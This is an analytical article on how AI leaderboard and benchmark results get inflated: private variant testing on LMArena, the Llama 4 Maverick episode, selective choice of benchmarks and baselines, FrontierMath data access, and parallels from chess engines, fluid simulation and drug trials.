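Singh and colleagues call private testing an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. Arena answered that its rules on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many variants as it liked as long as there was capacity. Arena said larger labs submitted more because they built more models. It also said it had run two to three times as many private tests for Cohere as for labs such as OpenAI or xAI.

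Both accounts can be largely true. In the same reply, LMArena promised that a future version of its policy would "explicitly state" that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the existing version did not. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* included this statement by mid-2025. Before then, a developer could read that Arena tested unreleased models without realising that a rival was testing 27 at a time.

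These numbers are weak evidence of who had access to private testing. Academic labs may have run no private tests because they didn't know they could, or because they rarely have several candidate models ready for release. Cohere ran nine, but only after its researchers had begun their study, so its tests don't show that everyone knew of the option. The Decoder reported that Arena told critics it tried to satisfy all requests "within our capacity", but Arena did not explain who had priority when capacity ran short.

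### Two live experiments

The script could count private variants but not see their scores. Singh and colleagues therefore entered variants of their own in March 2025.

Researchers submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling Arena that they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with confidence intervals of about 21 points on either side, and four other models ranked between them. If these are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points for each score and about 15 for the difference, so identical models would score at least 17 points apart roughly a quarter of the time.

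Arena, which gives the lower score as 1054, objected that the intervals overlap and that the gap is ordinary statistical noise. The gap is noise, but publishing only the higher score would have put the model eight or nine points above the average of the two.

The other experiment used two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. Cohere's internal tests had rated both as strong candidates for release, each slightly better on some benchmarks. On Arena they scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. Their confidence intervals also overlap, by five points, but scores with overlapping intervals can still differ significantly. The 38-point gap has a standard error of about 17 points, and equally good models would differ by that much or more only about 3% of the time, so Arena's voters probably did prefer one version.

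The 3% may be too low, because Singh and colleagues describe the two scores as "extreme ends" of those obtained, and a pair picked for its wide gap would look more significant than it was. Each experiment had only one pair, so neither gives an average gain. The identical copies show that luck alone can place two copies of the same model several ranks apart. The different versions suggest that Arena can reveal a preference between candidates that scored similarly on a developer's own tests.

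### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta used private testing and then advertised the score of a model it did not release. On 5 April 2025 it released Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights anyone could download. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) said Maverick performed well for its cost and cited an Arena score of 1417, which it credited to an "experimental chat version". *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that this score placed the experimental version second on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

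Interconnects' *Llama 4* describes many early user complaints that Maverick behaved quite differently on Arena than elsewhere, even with the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) that Meta recommended. The newsletter pointed to the phrase "experimental chat version" in Meta's announcement as the explanation, and called it "a major slight" to Meta's community that the company had not released the model behind its main result.

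On 8 April Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. In the statement that Willison reproduced, it wrote that "Meta's interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena also tested the downloadable version, Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct, which ranked 32nd by 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model* notes that older models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, ranked above it.

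The 30-place fall may have been smaller than it sounds, because The Decoder found that neighbouring models often had nearly equal scores. But luck in choosing among 27 variants would overstate a score by only about 13 to 22 points at ordinary vote counts, which is worth several places but probably not 30. Most of the fall must therefore have come from switching models. The score of 1417 may have been close to right for the experimental version, but presenting it as evidence about Maverick was an error.

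Meta told The Verge that it experimented with many kinds of variant, that this one was optimised for chat, and that it was curious to see what developers would do with the open model. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports this answer and adds that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, and that Meta had labelled this one "Experimental". Readers could not tell from the label that the score did not apply to the version they could download.

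The case also conflicts with Arena's account of its own rules. Replying to the audit a few weeks later, Arena wrote that it had "always" published results only for publicly available models. But the leaderboard had included a score for the experimental Maverick, which was not publicly available. Arena had evidently not made sure that Meta was releasing the same model.

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged* quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". If so, the problem went beyond Arena, and no single model that people could download had produced all the published scores. LeCun said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation.

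LeCun's remarks are an admission from a senior figure but not a first-hand account. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he had said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the original Llama. He was also leaving Meta after open disagreements with the company. He did not name the other benchmarks.

### Who received the battles

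Each battle produces data as well as a vote. Arena sends the user's prompt to both models, and a developer that runs its model on its own servers can record every prompt it receives. A developer whose model ran on someone else's servers had to use public data releases or ask Arena for up to 20% of the data from its model's battles. Developers whose models were in more battles could therefore learn more about what Arena's users ask.

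Singh and colleagues estimated each group's share from the number of battles its models had played. Open-weight models have downloadable weights and restrictive licences, while fully open-source models have permissive licences. The last column shows each share divided by the number of models.

| Group | Models | Share of data | Average per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | About 120 | 61.4% | 0.51% |
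| Open-weight | 83 | 29.7% | 0.36% |
| Fully open-source | 41 | 8.9% | 0.22% |

OpenAI had 20.4% of the Arena data and Google had 19.2%. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together had 68 times as much as the Allen Institute for AI, Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley combined. Much of that ratio reflects how many models the companies entered, so the average per model is a fairer measure of how Arena treated them. On average, a proprietary model received about 1.4 times as much data as an open-weight one and 2.4 times as much as an open-source one.

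Arena called Singh and colleagues' figure for open-source models wrong and put open models at 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because Arena's includes open-weight models such as Llama, which Singh and colleagues counted separately. Their open-source and open-weight categories add up to 38.6%.

The audit also compared how often individual models appeared. The highest daily rate for any Google or OpenAI model was 34% of battles, against 22% for xAI, 18% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka. The tenfold gap between the highest and lowest figures is far too large to be luck, but chance does inflate these maxima, especially for developers with many models. Each daily rate came from only 100 to 200 battles, and Google had 25 models on the site at some point in those months, while Reka had one.

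Arena said it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve users' experience. It also gave new models extra battles. These two policies explain some of the extremes, such as OpenAI's 34%, which was for GPT-4.5 on the day after the date in the model's name. The policies explain less well what happened on 19 March 2025, when a private Meta variant appeared in 27 of the script's 151 battles and the Allen Institute's new OLMo 2 model appeared in five.

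Uneven sampling need not bias the scores, because Arena weights votes to correct for it. But models with fewer battles have wider intervals, and their developers receive less data. Singh and colleagues urged Arena to adopt a rule that its own founders had proposed. If a pair of models has n votes so far, and v is the variance of its estimated win rate, the rule picks that pair with a probability proportional to

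√(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1))

The rule samples each pair of models in proportion to how much one more vote would reduce the uncertainty about that pair. With equal variances, a pair with 100 votes would appear about 31 times as often as one with 1,000. The rule takes no account of who made the models or how popular they are. Singh and colleagues saw no sign that Arena was using it.

### What the data is worth

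Entering more variants also gives a developer more data. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

Old Arena prompts are useful to developers because users repeat them. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. On average, a fifth of each month's prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates. Of the December prompts, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting close paraphrases. A developer with plenty of December data had therefore seen part of January's test. In July 2025 Arena tightened its limit on how many copies of the most common prompts count towards the ranking, a filter that removes about 10% of votes. This makes memorising popular questions less rewarding, but developers who know what kinds of questions users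 tend to ask still have an advantage.

The main evidence that Arena data raises scores is a fine-tuning experiment in which a Cohere model's win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%. Singh and colleagues consider this a low estimate because they did not tune the training settings and believe that some companies have five to ten times as much Arena data.

Arena is right that this is not a 112% gain on Arena itself. Measuring that would take the same experiment with human voters. There is little dispute that the data helps to some degree, though, since Arena shares conversations from private tests with developers "to help them improve their models". It is unclear whether the improvement extends beyond Arena, and one anecdote gives some reason for doubt. The Decoder reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy grew suspicious when a Gemini model ranked far ahead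 of the rest but did worse in his own use than Claude 3.5, which ranked much lower.

### Retired models

Arena's code listed 47 models as retired. Singh and colleagues found many more that had almost stopped appearing, which they defined as averaging ten or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025. They report that Arena had "silently" retired 205 of the 243 models, and that 64% of these were open-weight or open-source.

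The two statements can't both be correct, because 64% of 205 is 131 and the audit covers only 124 open models. The paper's breakdown by licence suggests that 205 is the total number of inactive models, including those Arena had listed, and that roughly 170 had disappeared without notice, still more than three times the number on the official list.

Proprietary models were modestly less likely to be inactive (80%) than open-weight (88%) or open-source (89%) models. Arena was far more likely to have announced the inactivity of proprietary models, listing 30% of them as retired but only 2.4% of open-weight ones.

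Arena has to retire some old models because their developers stop running them. Its rules also allowed it to retire a model after 3,000 votes if the same series had two newer models "and/or" if more than three developers offered better models at the same price or less. Singh and colleagues objected that nobody could audit a rule worded that way, especially since Arena hosted many of the models for free.

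Retiring a model can also distort the scores of the models that remain, as they showed with two simulations. In one, four models played 1,000 battles on mostly one kind of task and then 1,000 on mostly another. Model D was weak at the early tasks but usually beat B and C at the later ones. When D retired halfway, it finished too low because its score reflected only the early battles. B and C finished too high because they didn't face D in the later battles, and A finished too low because it missed the chance to beat D when D was a stronger rival.

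The share of Arena prompts that were not in English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a model that is good at Russian but was retired early would have too low a score today.

The other simulation tested the effect of gaps in the network of opponents. Seven models of known strength played 2,000 battles. Bradley–Terry ranked all seven correctly when any pair could meet, but misplaced four when each model could meet only certain others. Singh and colleagues warn that retiring many models could break up Arena's network, but do not show that it has. Arena keeps a retired model's old battles in the calculation, which helps keep the network connected. Neither simulation used Arena's real votes, so the size of any distortion is unknown.

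### How the rules changed

Arena rejected most of the audit's claims but changed several of its rules. The table's middle column combines the promises in Arena's reply with the version of the LMArena policy that followed.

| Matter | Before the audit | Mid-2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several private variants | Allowed in practice | Explicitly allowed, within capacity | The same |
| Private results | To the developer only | The same | The same |
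| Score when a privately tested model is released | Listed after 2,000 votes, private ones included | "Provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes arrive, if the developer tested more than ten variants in parallel | "Preliminary" until "enough" fresh votes arrive, however many variants there were |
| Match between tested and released versions | No guarantee | No written confirmation | Written confirmation for models listed before release |
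| Retired models | 47 listed in the code | Public list from 15 June | Public list |
| Votes behind the leaderboard | Partly published | All published from 1 July | "A fraction of the data" published |

The rule on written confirmation directly addresses the Maverick case. A developer may now have a score listed before release only if it publicly promises to make the model generally available within two weeks and confirms in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If Arena finds that they differ, it removes the model until it can test the public version. Developers must also keep every model on the leaderboard accessible for at least 30 days. The policy does not specify how Arena would detect a difference between versions, and developers must give written confirmation only for early listings.

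On 18 September 2025, Arena introduced a "preliminary" label that covers more models than the one it had promised. Arena had planned to mark scores only where a developer had tested more than ten variants, although even with ten identical variants, the best score is about 17 points too high after 1,000 votes each. The label now applies to any model that a developer tested anonymously and then released. But Arena no longer says how many fresh votes are enough, or whether it drops the private votes once the fresh ones arrive. If it keeps the private votes, the score will still be partly inflated by luck.

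Arena's current rule against halting a test covers only public models, so a developer can still withdraw an unreleased model at any time. The policy also reserves only 20% of battles for pairs of public models, so private variants can appear in up to 80% of battles.

Singh and colleagues most urgently asked Arena to publish the score of every variant, released or not. They also asked for a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time per developer, and disclosure of how many each developer had tested. The current policy contains none of these. Readers who see a "preliminary" score learn that private testing took place, but not whether the model was the only candidate or the best of 27. Arena adopted their proposal for a public list of retired models, but not their suggestion to retire the bottom 30% within each licence group. It still considers price and newer versions in the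 same series when deciding which models to retire.

In its mid-2025 policy, Arena promised to release every vote behind the public ranking, with the models' identities, so that anyone could reproduce the ranking. In the current version, it promises only "portions" of the data, which makes the leaderboard harder to check.

Arena's October text also omits two details that were in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026. The earlier text let developers of public models choose a system prompt for the test, and it gave "increased sampling for new and/or leading public models" as an example of how Arena might adjust the frequency of battles. If Arena has stopped allowing custom system prompts, a developer has one less way to make a model behave differently on Arena than it does for customers. But the new text doesn't forbid custom prompts, and it still allows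 adjustments for "overall user experience".

### Corrections to published scores

Since July 2025, Arena has kept a public log of changes to its leaderboards. That month it revised the weights that correct for uneven sampling, which widened the confidence intervals and produced more ties. In September it began removing votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

Several entries from 2026 show how much a score can depend on choices made after the votes come in:

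- On 13 January, Arena began applying its vote filters more consistently. It reported minimal changes in rank, but warned of larger shifts for models with few votes.
- On 5 May, it updated the score of OpenAI's gpt-image-2, two weeks after listing it, so that it would reflect "Arena's full user base". The earlier score had presumably come from only some of the users.
- On 12 May, it started counting votes from converted one-to-one chats, which contain longer and harder prompts than ordinary battles. It expected scores to shift slightly as it added votes from the previous two months.
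- On 12 July, it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. The model had joined those leaderboards in mid-June. Arena gave no reason.
- On 4 August, it replaced the scores that two versions of an image model had earned on an outside company's servers with scores from the developer's own.

The Claude Fable 5 entry is the hardest to interpret. Discarding the early votes would be right if the model or its settings had changed at the end of June, but the log contains no record of a change. It also contains no reason why the main text leaderboard, which had listed the model since 10 June, kept its June votes.

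The log records when Arena added or corrected a model but not the score before and after, so it cannot be used to measure how far preliminary scores fall once new users vote. That drop would be the most direct measure of the winner's curse on Arena. To calculate it, researchers would need each model's score from private votes alone and from later votes alone, with similar prompts and opponents in both periods. Otherwise, a change in what users ask could be mistaken for the effect of selection. Researchers would also need to know how many variants the developer tested before each release, which only Arena and the developers know.

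## Choosing the benchmarks and the systems compared against

Arena publishes a score for every public model it tests, whether or not the developer likes the result. A developer that does its own testing can run as many benchmarks as it wants, publish only the ones that went well and choose which rival systems to include in the comparison.

### How often a table of wins is available

Suppose two models are equally good, and each has a 50% chance of leading on any one of 20 independent benchmarks. There are 2²⁰ possible patterns of wins, or 1,048,576. The first model leads on four or fewer benchmarks in

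1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845 = 6,196

of them, or 0.6%. It therefore leads on at least five with a probability of 99.4%, and so does the second model. Either developer can almost always publish a five-row table in which its own model wins every row. If the developer had to name the five benchmarks before running them, its chance of winning all five would be 1 in 32, or 3%.

A weaker model often leads on enough benchmarks too. A model with only a 30% chance of leading on each of the 20 benchmarks will lead on at least five of them 76% of the time.

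Selecting favourable benchmarks also exaggerates the margin between models. Suppose the gaps between two models' scores average zero over 20 benchmarks, with a standard deviation of three points. The five gaps most favourable to one model would then average about 3.6 points, so reporting only those five would make that model look consistently better.

Adding rivals makes it harder to produce a table in which a model wins on every benchmark shown. With two equally good rivals instead of one, a model beats both on at least five of the 20 benchmarks 85% of the time. With five rivals, it beats them all on at least five benchmarks only 23% of the time. A developer can improve those odds by leaving some rivals out, which adds to the effect of choosing benchmarks.

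A model that does well on one mathematics test usually does well on another, so 20 real benchmarks offer fewer than 20 independent chances to win by luck. The wins may also be genuine. If a model leads on five coding benchmarks because it is better at coding, the only error is claiming that it is better in general.

### Cherry-picked datasets in time-series research

*Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the choice of datasets can change a forecasting method's ranking. It compared 13 methods for forecasting time series, which are sequences of measurements such as monthly sales, on different subsets of 13 datasets. Published studies in the field typically use about four datasets, and there are 715 ways to choose four from 13. If the most favorable four were chosen for each method, 46% of the methods could rank first and 77% could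 rank in the top three.

Depending on which three datasets were chosen, 54% of the methods could rank first and 92% could rank in the top three. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%, but 77% of the methods could still reach the top three.

Choosing datasets selectively could most help methods with erratic results. Informer, a transformer built for forecasting, ranked anywhere from first to last on single datasets, yet it could appear to be the best method on up to five well-chosen ones. ETS, an older statistical method, had one of the two best median ranks, and its rank varied much less. These percentages measure what a researcher could achieve by choosing datasets selectively, not how many researchers chose theirs after seeing the results. Roque and colleagues use "cherry-picking" for accidental choices as well as deliberate ones.

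*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) makes the same point with a deliberately bad change to a standard way of comparing two time series, which is to throw away the first quarter of each. The change was no improvement across the archive as a whole, but it beat the original method on every one of 20 hand-picked datasets. The paper also quotes another that used 48 of the archive's 85 datasets, and notes that an outsider cannot tell whether such a subset was chosen before or after the results came in.

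### Which benchmarks AI developers report

*GardenBench* (2026) observes that AI developers can include only the benchmarks on which a model does well in their release tables, and that outside researchers have sometimes measured lower scores than developers reported.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found that only five of the 56 benchmarks it sampled appeared in any of 11 commercial releases between April 2025 and March 2026. Seven releases reported MMLU, the multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and two reported none of the 56. Three releases included a test of social bias, and each reported the accuracy score from a benchmark called BBQ, either alone or with one other bias measure. A good BBQ score, even if correct, is weak evidence for a broad claim that a model is unbiased.

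By August 2026, leading developers were dropping MMLU from their tables. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and other leading models came with no score for MMLU or for MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Developers had moved to harder tests because several models had passed 90% on MMLU, so it no longer separated the best models from one another.

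But these were also the two benchmarks on which Indian models did best, so readers had no published GPT-5.6 score to compare with those results. The assessment warns against reading a missing score as a poor one, and adds that a developer may leave out a benchmark because of saturation, cost, strategy or marketing. Saturation is the easiest of these to check, because it shows in everybody's scores. If rivals still score 60% on a test that one developer has stopped reporting, saturation isn't the reason.

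A developer can also choose which subset or year of a benchmark to report. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) collected the benchmarks in the main tables of five release reports, from Anthropic, OpenAI and three Chinese developers. It had to match different names for the same subset of SWE-bench and merge different years of the AIME mathematics competition into one family. Two models with "AIME" scores may therefore have answered different questions.

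The audit kept only benchmarks that appeared in at least two of the five reports, assuming that a test several developers chose independently is not a one-off pick. This filter is also useful to readers, because no developer can put a benchmark on the shared list alone. It does not help when all the developers avoid the same test, and it excludes new benchmarks that only one developer has adopted.

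### A test for selective reporting

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tried to detect the effect of selection across the industry. It used scores from Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs some benchmarks itself and gathers results on others. A statistical model estimated each AI system's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, much as Bradley–Terry estimates the strengths of players. This put all the systems on one capability scale.

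The researchers then divided 41 benchmarks into 26 on which at least one of eight large developers had reported results and 15 on which none had. If developers trained their models for the tests whose results they publish, or published only flattering results, models should look more capable on the reported benchmarks. To keep the difficulty similar, the researchers compared only benchmarks from 2024 or later, nine reported and ten unreported.

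Models looked more capable on the reported benchmarks by 0.12 units, equivalent to two or three months of progress among the leading models. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, so the result is compatible with no effect.

This is some evidence that reported benchmarks are not wildly unrepresentative. It is much weaker evidence about individual releases, because a benchmark counted as reported for every model if even one developer had published a score on it. Suppose OpenAI publishes only the tests that GPT-5 wins and Google publishes only the tests that Gemini wins. Both sets go into the same group, and the two companies' selections largely cancel out. To detect this selection, researchers would have to compare each model's scores on the benchmarks in its own release table with its scores on the benchmarks its developer left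 out.

### FrontierMath and access to the questions

A developer can gain influence over a benchmark by funding its creation. Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, with money from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has both the problems and the solutions for all but 50. Epoch AI may test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

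Outsiders learned of this in stages. Under the contract, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the funder. Epoch AI asked before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Epoch AI then disclosed the funding, but not who owned the problems or had access to them. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known that an AI company was paying, although the contract allowed Epoch AI to tell them this.

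In a reply to the LessWrong discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu wrote that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that its staff had publicly called FrontierMath a "strongly held out" test. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer. He believed that OpenAI had reported its o3 score accurately, but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on problems whose solutions OpenAI did not have.

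None of this is evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. But even a developer that keeps a promise not to train on them can gain an advantage over rivals without access. It can privately score its models on the real questions, see which kinds of problem they fail, make training data of those kinds, and release the version that scores best.

Epoch AI's main safeguard was the set of 50 problems, which Besiroglu described as unseen by OpenAI. According to the later clarification, however, OpenAI would receive the problem statements but not the solutions. This protection is weaker because a company with the statements could hire mathematicians to solve them.

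The set is also small, with only 50 problems. If a model's true score were 25% on both groups of problems, the standard error would be 6.1 points on these 50 and 2.7 points on the other 250. The two measured scores would have to differ by about 13 points before luck became an unlikely explanation. Comparing them could therefore detect that a model had memorised many solutions, but not that it had a modest advantage. Epoch AI also promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly from the start, which lets readers judge the risk but does not reduce it.

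### AlphaZero and Stockfish

In December 2017, a developer's choice of settings for a rival became a public argument. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, announced that DeepMind's AlphaZero had taught itself chess and beaten Stockfish 8 without losing any of 100 games. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, replied that the result was "not particularly meaningful" because of the conditions. Doggers, in *AlphaZero Chess*, printed his criticism in full. He had four complaints:

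- Each program had exactly one minute per move. Stockfish's programmers had put a lot of work into recognising critical positions and spending more time on them, and a fixed time made that work useless.
- The version of Stockfish was a year old.
- Stockfish ran on 64 threads (parallel streams of calculation), far more than anyone had tested properly.
- It had one gigabyte of hash memory, where an engine stores positions it has already analysed. Romstad considered that much too small for so many threads.

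He expected a match under more normal conditions to produce many more draws. Hikaru Nakamura complained about the hardware instead, saying that AlphaZero ran on a Google supercomputer and Stockfish on something like his laptop. Nakamura was wrong about the match itself, because DeepMind used thousands of TPUs, its own AI chips, to train AlphaZero but only four to play.

A year later, DeepMind published a second match in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues). The match used the same processor and version of Stockfish as the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship, an independent competition. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018) gives the memory settings. The last two rows of the table follow from the results.

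| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Time | One minute per move | Three hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's processing | 64 threads | 44 processor cores |
| Stockfish's hash memory | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57% |
| Equivalent Elo lead | 100 points | 52 points |

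ChessBase's *Strategy University Vol. 4* describes the 2018 result as roughly the same as the 2017 one, with AlphaZero performing 104 Elo points above Stockfish, but that figure fits the 2017 match. AlphaZero's lead fell by about half between the matches. The drop was 48 points, with a standard error of about 17, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Draws rose from 72% to 84%, as Romstad had predicted. The problems he complained about can't explain the whole difference, because strong engines tend to draw more when they have longer to think, and AlphaZero had changed too.

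AlphaZero still beat Stockfish in later matches, though the 2017 match had exaggerated the margin. DeepMind also tested it against the newest development version of Stockfish, from January 2018, with almost identical results. A version with a strong library of opening moves won a good number of games when AlphaZero played Black but still lost the match. AlphaZero lost some of those games because it varied its own openings at random to avoid repetition.

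More time and memory could not settle whether the hardware was fair. Stockfish cannot use TPUs and AlphaZero was designed for them, so no single machine runs both programs as intended. DeepMind dealt with this partly by giving AlphaZero less thinking time. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time, and Pete reports that Stockfish came out ahead only when it had 30 times as long as AlphaZero. Results at several time ratios are more useful than a single match because readers who think the hardware was unequal can see how large a handicap would have changed the winner.

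### Weak baselines in fluid simulation

An expert on the rival system spotted the problem in the AlphaZero case within days, but in research on fluid flow, the use of weak comparison methods went largely unnoticed for years. Engineers describe fluids with partial differential equations, which relate how a quantity such as pressure changes in space to how it changes over time. Standard numerical methods solve these equations approximately, and many papers claim that a neural network can do this much faster.

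McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard method on such equations. They checked each for two conditions:

1. The comparison must be at equal accuracy or equal running time. A standard method can always run faster on a coarser grid at the cost of some accuracy. If a network is less accurate than the standard method, the standard method should get the same concession. Without this rule, a method could appear to be orders of magnitude faster than itself.
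2. The standard method must be an efficient one for that equation.

Sixty of the 76 papers (79%) broke at least one rule, two were doubtful and 14 were fair. The fair papers tended to claim smaller improvements. McGreivy and Hakim made these judgements themselves, but they passed a paper when they were unsure, so 79% is more likely to be too low than too high.

They also reran ten of the results against stronger baselines. In seven of the ten, the standard method beat the network.

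| Paper | Published result for the network | Result against a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, on two-dimensional flow | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Lu and colleagues | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Tang and colleagues | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

In the first of these, the original comparison ran the standard method on a 64-by-64 grid, but a different standard method matched the network's accuracy on a 7-by-7 grid. The ten reruns mostly covered well-known papers on simple one- and two-dimensional problems, so they do not give an average for the whole field.

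McGreivy and Hakim also found a sign of selective reporting. They examined 60 papers on another kind of network, which specialists know to be slower than standard methods. Only five of these papers mentioned relative speed in the abstract, compared with 61 of the 76 papers that claimed their method was faster. Three papers compared the network with a weaker baseline in the abstract and a stronger one later in the text.

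Much of this can happen without any wish to mislead. Choosing the best numerical method for an equation is difficult even for specialists, and many machine-learning researchers are not specialists in numerical methods. Researchers also have more reason to keep looking for a flaw in the comparison when their network loses than when it wins, so honest mistakes that favour the new method are more likely to reach publication.

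### When each company's drug wins

Medical researchers have studied the same problem in trials that compare a company's product with a competitor's. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006), Heres, Davis and colleagues reviewed manufacturer-funded trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. According to a later review, *Effectiveness of second generation antipsychotics*, the outcome favoured the sponsor's drug in nine out of ten of these studies. In the later review's own sample, five of six industry-funded trials that reported a difference favoured the sponsor's drug.

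The title of the 2006 paper describes a circle of drugs like the circles among Go programs. Such a circle could be real if each drug suited a different kind of patient. But trials of the same drugs also had different winners depending on the sponsor, which the drugs' own properties can't explain.

Heres and colleagues looked for the causes in the trials' design and reporting. They examined the doses, how quickly doctors increased them, which patients could enter, the statistical methods, the wording of the results, and repeated publication of the same trial. Giving a rival drug at an unsuitable dose is like running Stockfish with too little memory. The trial may accurately measure the difference between the two groups of patients and still be a poor guide for a doctor who would prescribe the rival at a better dose.

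Sponsors may also pick comparisons they have good reason to expect to win. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* found that sponsorship was the main factor associated with the results of trials of statins, which lower cholesterol, and offered selective funding as one explanation. A company that funds only its most promising comparisons would have a high success rate even if every trial were fair.

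Recent trials show the same pattern. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded only by industry (92%) and in 85 of 106 with mixed funding (80%). The gap between the two groups is more informative than either percentage, because the sample consists of highly cited trials, which may be more successful than most. However, the gap could also come from differences between the treatments the two groups tested.

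### Unequal settings for language models

A language model's test settings can matter as much as Stockfish's memory or a drug's dose. Testers can vary the prompt, the available tools, the number of attempts, and the reasoning effort, which is how much computation the model uses before answering. On tasks with many steps, the score also depends on the scaffold, the software that feeds the model information and carries out its actions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that scores often depend heavily on such choices, and that test settings often differ from those in released products.

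Allowing one model more attempts per question than another can create a large gap between their scores. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 50 questions correctly and a 10% chance on each of another 50. With one attempt per question, it scores 40% on average. If a question counts as solved when any of four attempts is right, it scores 67% on average. A developer who compared its model's four-attempt score with a rival's one-attempt score would report a 27-point lead even if the two models were identical.

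Chess tests of language models, for example, differ in how they treat illegal moves. Restricting Frisoni and colleagues' model to legal moves raised its rating by about 75 points, so a table that mixed strict and lenient rules would favour models tested under the lenient ones.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared three successive models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). Within each family, every model had the same scaffold, prompts and computing budgets, so any improvement from one release to the next comes from the model rather than from a more generous test.

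A model's name may not identify which version a tester used. The same study used Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that the UK AI Security Institute had received in two versions. The newer version was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. Anyone comparing a rival with "Mythos Preview" would therefore have to say which version they meant.

Identical settings are not always fair, however. A small budget may stop one model before it finishes and make no difference to another, and a scaffold built around one company's model may work poorly with rival models. Giving each system its best settings is a reasonable alternative if the tester puts equal effort into finding them for each system. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* takes the highest score when it has several for the same model under different settings. This avoids penalising a model for one bad setup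 but favours models that have been tested more often, just as best-of-N selection favours developers with more variants. As with AlphaZero's time handicaps, the most useful result is a score at each of several budgets, with the cost of each.

### When a choice of tests is informative

Developers cannot run every benchmark, and they have good reasons for many of their choices. A test on which every leading model scores above 90% does little to distinguish them. If a new ability has no established test, the first developer to build a system with it may have to write one. A company that sells a coding assistant should report coding benchmarks and can reasonably leave out poetry benchmarks.

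A table of benchmark wins is stronger evidence if the developer chose the benchmarks before seeing the results. Suppose the developer's model is either equal to a rival, leading on half of benchmarks, or clearly better, leading on 80%. If the developer names five benchmarks in advance, the model wins all five 33% of the time if it is better and 3% of the time if it is equal, so a clean sweep is about ten times as likely from a better model. If the developer instead runs 20 benchmarks and then picks five to report, a sweep is possible more than 99% of the time in both cases, so the same table is almost no evidence of which case is true. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they have results, is one way to prove when the developer chose the benchmarks.

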